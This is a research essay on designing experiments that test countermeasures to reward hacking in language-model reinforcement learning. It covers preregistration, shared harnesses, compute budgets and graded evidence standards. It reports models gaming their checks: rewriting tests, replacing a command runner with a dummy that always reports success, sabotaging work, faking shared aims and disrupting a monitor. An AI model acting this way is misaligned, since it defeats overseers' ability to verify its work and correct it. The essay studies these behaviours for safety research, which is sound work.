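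| Both tests pass but the GRPO change fails | "The penalty worked under Dr. GRPO but not under GRPO." |
| Both tests pass but the β change fails | "The penalty worked only in combination with a KL penalty." |
| Untreated models don't hack after a change | "We could not test the penalty in that configuration." |

None of these sentences covers PPO, larger models or runs longer than 200 steps. The plan takes 27 to 31 runs, or 324 to 372 GPU-hours. At the late November 2026 H200 price, that costs $2,200 to $2,600, excluding the costs of tuning and the monitor.

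### Objections to preregistration

Many findings about reward hacking began as surprises, so they could not have been preregistered. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) allows for this by exempting exploratory work, whose purpose is to find hypotheses for later tests. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) warns that if reviewers treat preregistration as a sign of quality, supervisors may steer students away from exploration. Labeling work as exploratory doesn't solve this on its own, because reviewers can still favor preregistered papers. It would do less harm if reviewers expected a preregistered plan only when a paper claims that a countermeasure works reliably.

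Methods also change quickly, so a plan can look outdated before the runs finish. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites evidence that preregistration can make projects longer and more stressful, although researchers who have tried it generally recommend it. But the delay can be short. The plan for *Does synthetic pre-training pay off on a microcontroller?* (2026) was registered on 13 August 2026, the first training run followed 11 days later, and an addendum for exploratory work was added on 5 October. Researchers can also register decision rules for later stages, as Vaccaro recommends, or publish dated revisions, as Zhang did.

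A more serious worry is that researchers will experiment until something works and only then write the plan. Some piloting is unavoidable in reinforcement learning, since a team has to find a loophole that the model discovers and a learning rate at which it trains properly. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers disclose how many variants they tried. New seeds protect better against a lucky pilot, but not against the choice of a configuration in which the countermeasure happens to work, so the plan above also changes the algorithm and β.

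Enforcement is weak because usually nobody checks the paper against the plan. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) discloses that its analysis code omitted the registered correction for multiple tests, though the results were strong enough that the correction would have changed nothing. Several studies have made departures from the plan easier to catch. For two of its three studies, *Readable Is Not Steerable* committed a digital fingerprint of every trained model before opening the test data, which makes it hard to substitute a better checkpoint later. The microcontroller study's results file has one row for each of its 430 planned entries, so a missing result would be obvious.

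A dishonest team could still do all its runs in secret and register afterwards. One easy defence for training experiments would be to take the seeds from a public random draw held after the registration date. The team could not have deliberately tried those seeds beforehand, and anyone with the code could later rerun a few of them.

Registered reports go further, because a journal reviews the plan before the data exist and commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Less publication bias and fewer false positives are plausible reasons for the gap, but researchers may also choose this format for riskier hypotheses, so the comparison doesn't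 show how much of the gap the format caused.

For *The pre-registration experiment* (2020), Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues organized a NeurIPS workshop around an alternative publication model based on preregistration. They argued that rewarding only positive results leads researchers to leave out negative ones. The papers appeared in PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*. Preregistration did not become standard in machine learning, and *Reproducibility* noted in 2025 that AI venues still did not require it. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) now calls for alignment researchers to preregister their protocols.

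Review before the runs would suit an expensive test of a countermeasure that a developer intends to use, because reviewers could ask for a different algorithm or a stricter margin while changes are still cheap. For a $2,500 experiment, waiting months for reviewers could cost more than the runs. A dated public plan with new seeds gives much of the same protection against selective reporting, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will publish a negative result.

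## Shared open training harnesses

A training harness is reusable code that bundles the environment, reward, training loop and evaluation, so that other teams can run the same experiment. Sharing one means that only the first team has to build the experiment and that several teams can divide up the runs in a full grid, though the total number of runs stays the same.

### One configuration per team

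Nine teams could split the 90-run grid of three algorithms and three KL coefficients by taking one configuration each. Each team would train two arms with five seeds per arm, for a total of 10 runs. This would cost each team about $410 at the $41 per run that Wong and colleagues paid, or about $830 at the H200 price of late November 2026.

The first team to run an experiment pays more than later teams because it has to build it. Building it probably accounts for most of the $4,800 that Wong and colleagues spent on GPUs beyond their reported runs. The first team to use a new algorithm also pays more, because it has to tune the algorithm and will probably lose some runs. If it plans 10 runs, tries five learning rates first and has three runs fail, it pays for 18.

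| Team | What it pays for | GPU rental in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The first team, using GRPO | Building the experiment, then 10 runs | $5,210 |
| The first to use PPO and the first to use Dr. GRPO | 18 runs each | $740 each |
| The other six | 10 runs each | $410 each |

The total is about $9,150, plus perhaps a week of engineering for each new algorithm. If all nine teams had built their own experiments, they would have spent about $46,900 on GPUs, even without tuning the new algorithms. A single team running the whole grid would also pay about $9,150, so the harness saves money only if the alternative is nine separate projects.

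When every team runs a different configuration, nobody can separate the effect of the configuration from that of the team. PPO with no KL penalty might look worse than GRPO only because the team that ran it used a different library version. To check for this, the other eight teams could each train two untreated models in the first team's configuration, which adds 16 runs and about $660. If one team's models start hacking much later than everyone else's, its set-up probably differs in a way that affects the results.

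Before anyone trains a model, the teams should also agree on who runs which configurations and promise to publish the results. Otherwise, the configurations in which the countermeasure failed may be the ones missing from the grid.

Once the 45 untreated runs are public, a team testing a new countermeasure needs only 45 treated runs, which cost about $1,850. But every countermeasure is then compared with the same untreated models, so if one of those models happened not to find the hack, all the countermeasures would look slightly less effective than they are.

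### What five releases contain

The run_tests() code from Wong and colleagues has the best record of outside use. Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Virginia Tech ran it on different GPUs for their study of audits, and their untreated model hacked in 53% of its answers by the end of training. They had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of the original because pilot runs at a higher rate became unstable within 40 steps. A user of the code commented on Manifund that it "replicates". In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models in an almost identical environment, with the same rewards and the same prompt sentence about run_tests(), and hacking took over there too. Wong and her co-authors have since released the medical chat environment with *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* and the biography environment with *Designing Effective Monitor-Based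 Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

The UK AI Security Institute released four programming environments, along with its trained models, synthetic documents, evaluation code and all its settings. It did not release the training code, which depends on internal infrastructure, but wrote a guide to repeating the work with TRL, an open-source training library. The institute's own trainer was asynchronous, so following the guide with TRL's standard trainer gives a slightly different experiment. The trained models are useful even without the training code. One reader deleted a model's written reasoning before it answered, and the model still hacked in all 20 samples.

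In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) released an arithmetic puzzle in which the model edits two files, one containing its solution and the other the test. The model can cheat by changing the target number or rewriting the test. Only two of the eight models they tried learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. Most of the others did so after fine-tuning on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which happened to contain cheating. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reused the puzzle with eight seeds, but Aria Wong is one of its authors, so it is not fully independent of the run_tests() project.

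EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a library called djinn with about 750 programming problems and 26 kinds of loophole. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker shows whether a program really works.

The cheapest release is *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) from Prime Intellect, a company that sells computing for AI training. In it, a small Llama model writes short texts that must follow rules such as "do not use any commas". The reward also includes a hidden bonus for a planted word, such as "silver", so a simple word search detects every hack. At $0.64 per run, 90 runs would cost about $58.

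| Release | Models | Cost of one run | Training method | Outside use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| run_tests() | Qwen3-4B | 12 H200 GPU-hours, or about 49 on older A100s | GRPO, in Verl | Hacking reproduced |
| AI Security Institute | Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion), GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) | Not stated | DAPO, in a private trainer based on TRL | A reader tested one released model |
| Countdown-Code | Eight models, 3 to 8 billion | At most 120 A40 GPU-hours | GRPO, in Verl | Hacking reproduced, in TRL |
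| djinn | Qwen3 (8 and 14 billion) | Not stated | Reinforcement learning, algorithm not named | None known |
| Planted words | Llama 3.2 (1 billion, some runs with 3 billion) | $0.64 and 30 minutes | The company's hosted training service | A beta tester planted "goblin-themed" speech |

Outsiders have reproduced reward hacking more often than the effect of any countermeasure. None of these releases includes a countermeasure that already works under several algorithms. Verl and TRL both offer alternatives to GRPO, and changing the KL coefficient β usually means editing one line, but someone still has to define screening for PPO and write the code for it.

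### What makes results comparable

A harness has to pin the version of every library it uses. Wong and colleagues put a pinned copy of Verl in their repository and wrote most of their changes as separate code around it, which should make later upgrades easier. A harness also has to include its data files, which matter as much as the code. Saxena, a reader trying to replicate the results, could not find the problem sets listed in the documentation.

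The settings file is not a reliable record of what happened in a run. The files from Deng and colleagues specify an 8-bit version of AdamW, but that version was incompatible with how the software split the model across GPUs, so the software silently switched to standard AdamW. Anyone who rebuilt the experiment from the files could have used a different numerical optimizer without knowing it. At the AI Security Institute, a configuration error gave some models a prompt describing loopholes they had already learned about from documents, and these runs produced some of the worst misbehaviour in the study. A useful run record therefore stores what the program actually loaded, including the full prompt.

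Teams also need to use the same definition of a hack. Wong and colleagues counted an answer as a hack only if it failed the real tests. Deng and colleagues also counted correct solutions that came with a fake or weakened run_tests(). Wong and colleagues' untreated models would have a hack rate of 79% by the first definition and up to 93% by the second.

Common baselines are necessary for the same reason. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that adjusting the advantages of suspected hacks reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B from 79.0% to 18.1%. Wong and colleagues also started from about 79%, and their penalty with a perfect monitor reduced hacking to about zero. Even with similar starting rates, ranking the two methods would be fair only if both experiments had used the same problems, definition of a hack and quality of monitor.

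Teams should also publish the outcome of every seed, as *hacktrace* (2026) does. Of its ten runs without a penalty, seven ended in hacking, two collapsed and one stayed honest. *hacktrace* measures hacking as the gap between the share of problems that pass the visible tests and the share that pass all of them. The collapsed models solved nothing and had a gap of zero, so they look better on this measure than the honest one, whose gap was 8 percentage points.

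Detailed logs also let other researchers answer questions the original team didn't ask. Deng and colleagues recorded every answer from 325 runs, which took about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours, and plan to publish the logs. They used logs from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model to build a simulator that predicts when hacking will reach half of all answers. For eight new settings with Qwen3-4B, its predictions of the typical starting point of hacking were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs in each setting. The ten small runs took 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model took. However, all 325 runs used GRPO, so researchers cannot use the logs to learn what PPO would do.

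Researchers who start from a released checkpoint don't have to repeat the early part of a run. Li and colleagues started all their run_tests() arms from a model saved at step 80, so each arm took only about two GPU-hours. This design tests whether a countermeasure can remove a hack the model has already learned, not whether it stops the model from discovering one. All the arms also share the chance events of the first 80 steps, so new seeds after that point vary less than runs started from scratch would.

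Null results should be shared too. EleutherAI published its failure to get Qwen3 models to hack much. A team that had seen only the run_tests() results would expect these models to hack readily, and might spend weeks looking for a bug in its own code when they didn't.

### When everyone inherits the same fault

Teams that share a harness also share its mistakes. EleutherAI found that many of the apparent hacks in its reinforcement-learning runs were genuine attempts at a solution that contained bugs, which the flawed checkers missed because they ran too few tests. Later versions of djinn have fewer of these false hacks. If nine teams had used the early version, all nine would have overestimated hacking, and their agreement would have made the overestimate look reliable.

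An evaluation can also work for one model and fail for another. The AI Security Institute started from misbehaviour tests that Anthropic had designed for its own Claude models. With smaller open models, the automated judges marked gibberish, confusion and misread questions as misaligned. The institute's researchers noticed the errors because they read the transcripts, and they rewrote the judging instructions.

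Some faults are in the training library, which few researchers check. Training systems usually generate answers with one program and update the model with another, and rounding makes the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Khatri and colleagues reduced this mismatch by computing the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers, which raised the performance ceiling of one recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. Every team whose harness lacked the fix would have measured the lower ceiling, however many seeds it ran. Such a fault cancels out of a comparison if it lowers both arms equally, but distorts the comparison if it affects one arm more. That could happen if rounding disturbs rare tokens most and the hack starts out as a rare token.

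The possibility of a fault in a shared harness limits how much repeated experiments can prove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the harness has a fault that would make even a useless countermeasure pass in every configuration. Nine passes out of nine then multiply the odds that the countermeasure works by at most 1/0.10 = 10. If the odds start even, confidence cannot rise above 91%, even with more teams or seeds.

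Results from a harness can also mislead without any bug, because its environment is unusual. In Prime Intellect's experiments with planted words, the model generally learned a word faster if it already used that word more often. "Midnight", which appeared in 1.6% of stories at the start, reached half of them after 18 steps. "Ocean", at 0.5%, took 44 steps, and "Tuesday", at 0.2%, was still just short of half after 100. Deng and colleagues found exceptions to this pattern in their programming environment, where a model that hacked more often at first could take much longer to reach 50%.

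A countermeasure can also seem more effective in one environment than in another. In Countdown-Code, inoculation prompting almost eliminated hacking in two models once Khalifa and colleagues removed the instruction. In the run_tests() environment, its results varied widely between runs. The models and the wording also differed, so the environment may not be the only cause. Still, if everyone had used only Countdown-Code, inoculation prompting would seem more reliable than it does now.

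Tests of whether hacking spreads to new tasks need particular care. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, models trained on Countdown-Code also hacked more than the untrained model on two sets of programming problems. The researchers had modified both sets to use a file layout very similar to Countdown-Code's, so some of the spread may come from the familiar layout.

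### A second implementation

A second team can guard against faults in a shared harness by writing the experiment again in its own. If each harness has a 10% chance of a misleading fault and the faults are independent, there is a 1% chance that both mislead. If a countermeasure passes in both, confidence that it works could then rise from 50% to as much as 99%.

Faults in the two harnesses are rarely independent, because the second team usually reuses the first team's problems and tests. Suppose each harness has a 4% chance of a fault in the shared parts and a 6% chance of a fault in its own code. Both would give misleading results about 4% of the time, which limits confidence to about 96%. An AI agent or engineer who translates the first program line by line may also copy its mistakes, so the second team should work from a written description of the experiment.

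Countdown-Code has come closest to this kind of check. Khalifa and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with Verl and found that it cheated by changing the target number, never by rewriting the test. Li and colleagues trained the same model with TRL, and changing the target was again the main hack, so a quirk of one library probably doesn't explain the behavior. Both experiments used the same puzzle and mostly the same settings, so a fault in those could still explain it.

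Rewriting everything could cost more in engineers' time than the whole grid costs in GPU time. But the teams don't need to repeat the whole grid in the second harness. Ten runs in one configuration cost about $410 and would expose any fault large enough to reverse the main result in that configuration. The next step would be to add a second configuration with a different algorithm, since faults in a library often affect only one algorithm.

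The hack detector is the cheapest part to duplicate, because a new detector can rescore saved answers without any training. Khalifa and colleagues compared their judge model for ordinary programming problems with human labels. Chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. That is enough to detect a large change in hacking, but it could hide a small one. For the run_tests() environment, a second team could write its own detector in a day or two and read every answer on which the two detectors disagree. This would probably find more errors per dollar than running five more seeds.

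### Who keeps the code working

Research code breaks as the libraries it depends on change. EleutherAI had trouble setting up one software environment that could train both Gemma and Qwen models. Pinning library versions prevents breakage for a while, but the pinned versions eventually won't run on new GPUs or support new models, and upgrading them may change the results.

Few people have a reason to maintain a shared training harness. Wong built the run_tests() project largely alone, and researchers in her position get more credit for a new paper than for answering questions about missing files. The AI Security Institute has staff, but they maintain an internal trainer that outsiders can't use. Prime Intellect has a commercial reason to keep its environments running, and it offered free training to anyone who submitted a reward-hacking experiment. But those experiments run on the company's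 own service, and if it changed the software or withdrew the model, nobody could repeat the old runs exactly.

Maintenance takes little computing. One untreated run and one run with the loophole closed, repeated every month, would show whether an update had changed when the model starts hacking or how well it learns. At the H200 price of late November 2026, this costs about $165 a month, or $2,000 a year. A day of an engineer's time each month would cost several times as much, so a funder who wants a pooled grid should budget for a maintainer as well as GPUs.

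Correcting a detector or improving the default learning rate in a shared harness means that new results can't be compared with old ones. Maintainers can number each release, keep old releases available and rerun the baselines whenever they change something that affects the score.

### Countermeasures tuned to the harness

If many teams use one harness, some countermeasures will succeed by luck. Suppose 40 useless countermeasures each have a 5% chance of passing the standard test. There is an 87% chance that at least one will pass, and the teams whose countermeasures failed may never publish their results. Preregistration by each team does not solve this, because a useless countermeasure can pass by luck even if all 40 plans are sound.

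Teams also adapt their methods to what they know about the environment. For example, a team that uses the run_tests() code can choose a penalty that exactly fits the code's reward values. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to choose orders of training problems that delayed hacking by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orders. They confirmed the delay in real runs, but on the same pool of problems, so a new pool would be a harder test. Li and colleagues reduced the risk of tailoring their audits to one environment by testing them in two, with different models, rewards and training libraries.

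Maintainers could keep some loopholes private and let each team test its finished countermeasure on them once. Wong and colleagues did something similar on a small scale to check what their models had learned. They always named the function run_tests() during training but drew from ten similar names during evaluation, so a model could not succeed by memorizing one name.

With its 26 kinds of loophole, djinn would suit this approach. In a fine-tuning experiment, EleutherAI trained models on examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When the models weren't asked to look for loopholes, GPT-OSS 20B exploited about 25% of the new ones and Qwen3 32B fewer than 5%. A countermeasure tested on the Qwen model would have almost nothing to prevent, so the maintainers would first need a model that reliably learns to hack in djinn through reinforcement learning.

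## Which checks small teams and large laboratories should run

Running public code still takes GPUs, and some teams have far more of them than others. A check that a large laboratory could finish in an afternoon might occupy a university group's only machine for weeks.

### Who has the compute

In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and some of the better-equipped could use four for weeks. Most respondents (85%) had no budget for cloud computing, and one reported waiting up to three days to use the university's machines.

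The survey was small, but published papers suggest much the same. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that accepted papers on large pre-trained models typically used four GPUs. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) covered three language-processing conferences and found that, among the 2025 papers that gave a GPU count, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more.

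Each run of Wong and colleagues' run_tests() experiment takes about 49 GPU-hours on A100s, the most common GPU in these papers. Four A100s would finish a six-run comparison in three days, so the typical academic can manage it. The 26-run sweep would take 13 days and require access that only better-equipped academics have. The 90-run grid would occupy their machine for 46 days. These times exclude tuning and failed runs.

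Public computing programmes help some of the others. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. But researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three-quarters of the computing time on shared national machines between 2014 and 2023. The National Science Foundation has awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to operate the permanent resource, according to Bruch (2026). Ninety runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each would cost nearly as much as two years of that award provides. According to *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), university computing capacity grows by about 18% a year, compared with 78% in industry.

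Safety researchers can also apply for dedicated funding. MATS, a 12-week research fellowship, gives fellows in technical subjects up to $16,000 a month for compute, and Anthropic gives its safety fellows about $15,000 a month for four months. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's training service, and its *Tinker* announcement lists general research grants starting at $5,000. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of about £450,000, and can add computing credits. It has closed to applications, and the institute considers a similar programme in 2026 unlikely.

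The table compares these sums with the prices of a 90-run grid (about $12,400, including tuning, PPO's critic and failures) and one 16,000-GPU-hour run (about $152,000). It uses an exchange rate of $1.30 to the pound.

| Source of compute | Amount | Small grids it would buy | Large runs it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines, smallest research grant | $5,000 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| MATS, technical fellow, 12 weeks | Up to about $44,000 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
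| Thinking Machines, largest safety grant | $50,000 | 4 | 0.3 |
| Anthropic fellow, four months | About $60,000 | 4.8 | 0.4 |
| UK AI Security Institute, average award | About $585,000 | 47 | 3.8 |

This comparison overstates what the grants can buy, because Tinker credits are good only on Tinker and an Alignment Project award may have to pay salaries too. Even so, a fellow in one of these programmes can afford a small grid, while a researcher outside them may have no funding. Funding can also arrive after the money is spent. Nanda explained on Manifund that Wong ran up the $7,909 bill for the first run_tests() study before gaining access to a MATS compute budget.

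None of the fellowships would pay for even one large run. OpenAI acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that depends on frontier models and a lot of compute. Any evidence small teams contribute about frontier training will therefore mostly have to come from small models.

### What a small model can predict

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) is the best test so far of whether hacking persists as models grow. It uses toy environments in which language models move around small grids drawn in text. The model receives one reward, and a hidden score records what the designers wanted. In Boat Race, for example, the model earns points for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. It can collect points without completing any by stepping back and forth over one arrow.

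Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all learned the back-and-forth trick when trained using GRPO with a KL coefficient (β) of 0.01. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the visible reward reached about 22 while the hidden score stayed near zero, compared with about 50 for completing laps.

In another task, a shortcut carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. At 7 billion parameters, two of three seeds reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. At 14 billion, the figures were about 40 and 25. The larger model did better on both, but the gap between visible reward and hidden score was still about 15 points.

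Model size mattered more in a task with no flaw in the reward, where the model has to cross an island without stepping into water. The model loses a point for each step, and the smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode early. In one run, a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, near the maximum, but this did not happen reliably with other seeds.

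Çağatan and Zhao used the same settings at every model size, which may make the comparison unfair because a learning rate that suits the smallest model may not suit the largest. They also ran out of budget and stopped training the 14-billion-parameter models on both hacking tasks before they had converged. They tried one other algorithm, GiGPO, which compares individual actions taken from the same position as well as whole attempts. It led to the same failures in the two tasks where they used it.

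The study therefore suggests that an easy hack can survive a ninefold increase in size. It gives little evidence about whether a countermeasure would, because none of the changes tested stopped the hacking. For instance, a small bonus for more varied output had no effect on the hacking, and a bonus ten times larger produced incoherent text.

Whether results from small models carry over to larger ones probably depends on their cause. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels part of a heavy penalty at any model size because the arithmetic doesn't involve the number of parameters. A developer whose trainer uses the same division should therefore take seriously any failure it causes, even one found in a four-billion-parameter model.

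A success is harder to extrapolate, even if it held under several algorithms. A larger model may find a hack that the small one never tried, or write an explanation that the monitor accepts. Some methods that led early in Khatri and colleagues' long runs later fell behind, even on plain mathematics accuracy.

A team could test whether the algorithm's influence changes with model size by training models of 1.5, 4 and 14 billion parameters under two algorithms, with two arms and three seeds. If GPU time grows in proportion to model size, these 36 runs would take about 700 GPU-hours and cost $4,800 at the late-November H200 price, before tuning. The 90-run grid takes 1,080 GPU-hours and covers only one size. If the two algorithms gave similar results at the smallest size but differed more at each larger one, the small-model agreement would be a poor basis for predicting a frontier run. With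 three seeds, the team would detect only large changes, and 14 billion parameters is still far from the frontier.

### Anthropic's production experiment

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic ran the experiment that is most important for developers and also hardest to check. They first taught models about several hacks, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt, then trained them in programming environments that the company had used to train its real products. The models learned to hack, and they also misbehaved in tests unrelated to programming rewards, where they sabotaged work, cooperated with malicious people and pretended to share their developers' aims. Preventing the hacking, making safety training more varied and using inoculation prompting all helped.

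Outsiders can copy the hacks, the method of writing documents and most of the tests, but not the production environments, the starting models or their earlier training. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, the models hacked consistently but showed wider misbehaviour inconsistently. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether this is because the original result depends on Claude, the environments or some training setting.

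In 2026, two MATS fellows trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on a varied set of programming environments, with no KL penalty and no documents or hints about the hacks. Both models found hacks on their own. GPT-OSS replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success, and it often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. Both models also hacked more in some environments not used in training.

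Yet on Anthropic's six misalignment tests, the trained models scored about zero, except that Kimi sometimes disrupted a monitor, as it had before training. The fellows then tried to provoke misbehaviour by telling GPT-OSS during training that hacking was evil and forbidden. It soon hacked as much as before and still didn't misbehave elsewhere.

Both models developed broader misbehaviour when the fellows fine-tuned them on examples of insecure code, so they were capable of it. But the reinforcement learning may have been too weak to produce it. The fellows had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, and GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens late in its run. The fellows also suspect they may have tried too few seeds and settings. Their trained models are public, but the full environment code is available only on request.

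One reader commented that several private attempts to produce the wider misbehaviour through reinforcement learning had failed and gone unpublished. If so, the published record overstates how easily this misbehaviour arises. Publishing every outcome would correct this, but testing more optimizers, KL coefficients and seeds in each successful paper would not.

### Which setting to change next

The next run should change the factor most likely to provide another explanation for the result. Anthropic and the fellows used different models and environments, and only Anthropic's models had learned about the hacks in advance. The factor to change is probably one of these three differences rather than the algorithm. Repeating the fellows' experiment with PPO would leave all three in place.

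A better experiment would give GPT-OSS 120B the synthetic documents and then train it in the fellows' environments. The fellows suspect that such documents lead a model to associate hacking with a malicious character. If the documents explain the difference in results, misbehaviour should appear. The institute's GPT-OSS models never learned to hack from documents alone, but this should matter less in the fellows' environments, where GPT-OSS finds hacks without help.

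How hacking spreads seems to depend heavily on the model. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment, Qwen models got much better at new exploits only when the prompt asked them to hack, while GPT-OSS models got better whether or not it did. A team that tested only one family would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

A model's earlier training can matter more than its size. Çağatan and Zhao also tested two versions of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters on Boat Race without training them further. The version that reasons at length had a hidden score of 48, close to the maximum, and the other scored −9. Telling the weaker version to complete laps raised its score to 22. A team that moves from a small model of one kind to a large model of another can't attribute the difference in results to size.

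Teams testing a heavy penalty with an unreliable monitor should vary the algorithm first, because GRPO may cancel much of the penalty. For a hack detector or a probe, a new environment is a better test than a new algorithm, which may produce the same kinds of hack.

When two explanations are equally plausible, a team can start with the one that is cheaper to test. A pair of runs with another model of the same size costs about $165 at the late-November price, plus tuning. A pair with a 14-billion-parameter model would cost about $580. Moving a countermeasure to PPO may take a week of an engineer's time, or about $3,000, before the first run. A new environment is the most expensive change if the team has to build it, but one of the cheapest if someone has already released a suitable one.

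### One requirement for everyone

Supporters of a uniform requirement want every paper on a countermeasure to run the same grid, which would make papers easier to compare. For example, Ackermann et al. and Ono et al. got very different results for plain Dr. GRPO on the same task, perhaps partly because they searched different ranges of β. A standard list of values would have removed that difference in method.

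A single list of β values would suit some tasks and not others, because a value that clearly restrains the model on one task may hardly restrain it on another. It would make more sense to standardize how widely and finely teams search, and to require the same search for the untreated arm.

A standard grid would also stop teams from choosing only the settings in which their countermeasure works. This seems to me the best reason to have one, although teams would soon learn to tune their methods to the grid. A paper could then report success in all nine configurations while using only one small model, one environment and one hack detector. Readers might find that more reassuring than an honest report from a single configuration.

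Supporters add that whoever makes a claim should pay to test it, because otherwise each team that builds on the method has to discover its limits separately. Charging the claimant is fair when the claimant is the one who benefits. But under a uniform rule, a student with a new idea would pay as much as a company that wants to use the idea in a product, although the company has far more at stake.

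The main objection is that the requirement would exclude small teams. A $12,400 grid would use most of an Anthropic fellow's compute for one month, and 85% of the academics in Khandelwal's survey had no cloud budget. Supporters can answer that funders could lend compute to those teams. They can also cite *Resource Democratization*, in which Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues surveyed more than 500 US researchers and found them more worried about talent and data than about compute. But that survey covered AI research in general, and many respondents would never have needed to train a language model 90 times.

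Critics also say that researchers would test fewer ideas. Suppose a funder has $50,000, one idea in 20 works, and a six-run comparison costs $500. Assume that good ideas always pass this comparison and useless ones pass 5% of the time. The funder could screen about 70 ideas and pay $2,150 for a 26-run sweep of each of the seven or so that pass. On average, three or four of those would work. If the funder ran a full grid for every idea, the money would cover only four ideas, and the chance that any of them worked would be less than one in five.

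Supporters are right that this plan fails if researchers publish after the first stage and skip the second, because about half of the ideas that passed the screening would be useless. The requirement should therefore apply to claims that a method works in general, not to reports of a first result.

The ideas lost could include good ones, since compute is a poor guide to a paper's influence. Chen and colleagues found that the 20% of papers with the most GPU capability accounted for 84–90% of the total each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27–32% of the citations. But citations don't show that a result is correct, and a popular countermeasure that fails elsewhere wastes more of other people's money than an obscure one.

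The last objection to a grid is that it tests many configurations at the wrong scale. Ninety runs with a four-billion-parameter model can't show what a model a hundred times larger would do. I agree with the grid's supporters that a failure in a small model is still worth finding before anyone pays for a large run, but finding it usually takes a few well-chosen runs, and the rest of the grid adds little.

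### What conferences ask for

Conferences mostly require disclosure. In 2024, NeurIPS asked authors whether they reported error bars and what variation the bars covered. It also asked for each experiment's hardware and running time, and advised authors to disclose whether the whole project had used more compute than the reported experiments. The language-processing conferences that share ACL's reviewing system asked authors to report total GPU-hours and state clearly whether a result came from a single run. None of these questions required a minimum number of seeds or a second algorithm.

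Hao and colleagues reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and found that only 16.5% reported the number of GPUs used. Reporting tended to be better at conferences that enforced such disclosures. For 140 papers, the researchers could compare the published number with the first author's own account, and 46% of these first authors reported using more GPUs than the paper stated. Some suggested that the extra GPUs had gone to experiments left out of the paper. Readers would need to know about those experiments to judge how selective the published results are.

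Reporting of hardware has improved, at least in language processing. Chen and colleagues found that the share of papers giving both the type and number of GPUs rose from about 15% in 2020 to 49% in 2025. Conferences could also ask for details that take authors almost no extra work to provide, such as the outcome of every seed, the values of β tried for each arm, and the number of runs that failed or went unreported.

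### Requirements that rise with the claim

Under a graded rule, a claim would need more evidence as more people depend on it. The prices below are for the four-billion-parameter model unless otherwise marked in the table.

| Claim | Evidence | Extra cost | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It reduced hacking in our experiment" | All settings, the outcome of every seed and the number of variants tried | Almost nothing | Reviewers, from the logs |
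| "It works across training methods" | A targeted sweep with a plan fixed in advance | About $2,150 for 26 runs, before tuning | Another team, by rerunning part of the sweep |
| "We can rely on it in this product" | An independent repetition and a test in the production setup | About $8,000 for the repetition, and $305,000 for a pair of 16,000-GPU-hour runs | An outside evaluator with access to the developer's training system |

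The $8,000 covers 26 runs and two weeks of an engineer's time to write a second implementation. The $305,000 is only an example, since a real production run may be much larger or smaller.

Under this rule, a small team could publish an exploratory result with the six runs it can already afford. It would need a sweep only to make a general claim, and the smallest Tinker grant would more than cover the price of the 26 runs. Reviewers would have to enforce the distinction, because a paper can call its experiments exploratory and still claim in its title that the method prevents reward hacking. If a paper doesn't include a sweep, reviewers could ask authors to name the algorithm, model and environment in the abstract.

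The developer that relies on the claim should meet the third requirement. The inventors of a countermeasure may not know that a company has adopted it, and they could not test it in that company's training system. The developer knows which algorithm it uses, has the GPUs and would suffer much of the harm from a mistake.

A production test would use the developer's own trainer, starting model, monitor and reward code. The developer could insert a known loophole and train two copies of the model, one with the countermeasure and one without. To save compute, both copies could start from a late checkpoint of an earlier run, provided the model has not yet learned the hack.

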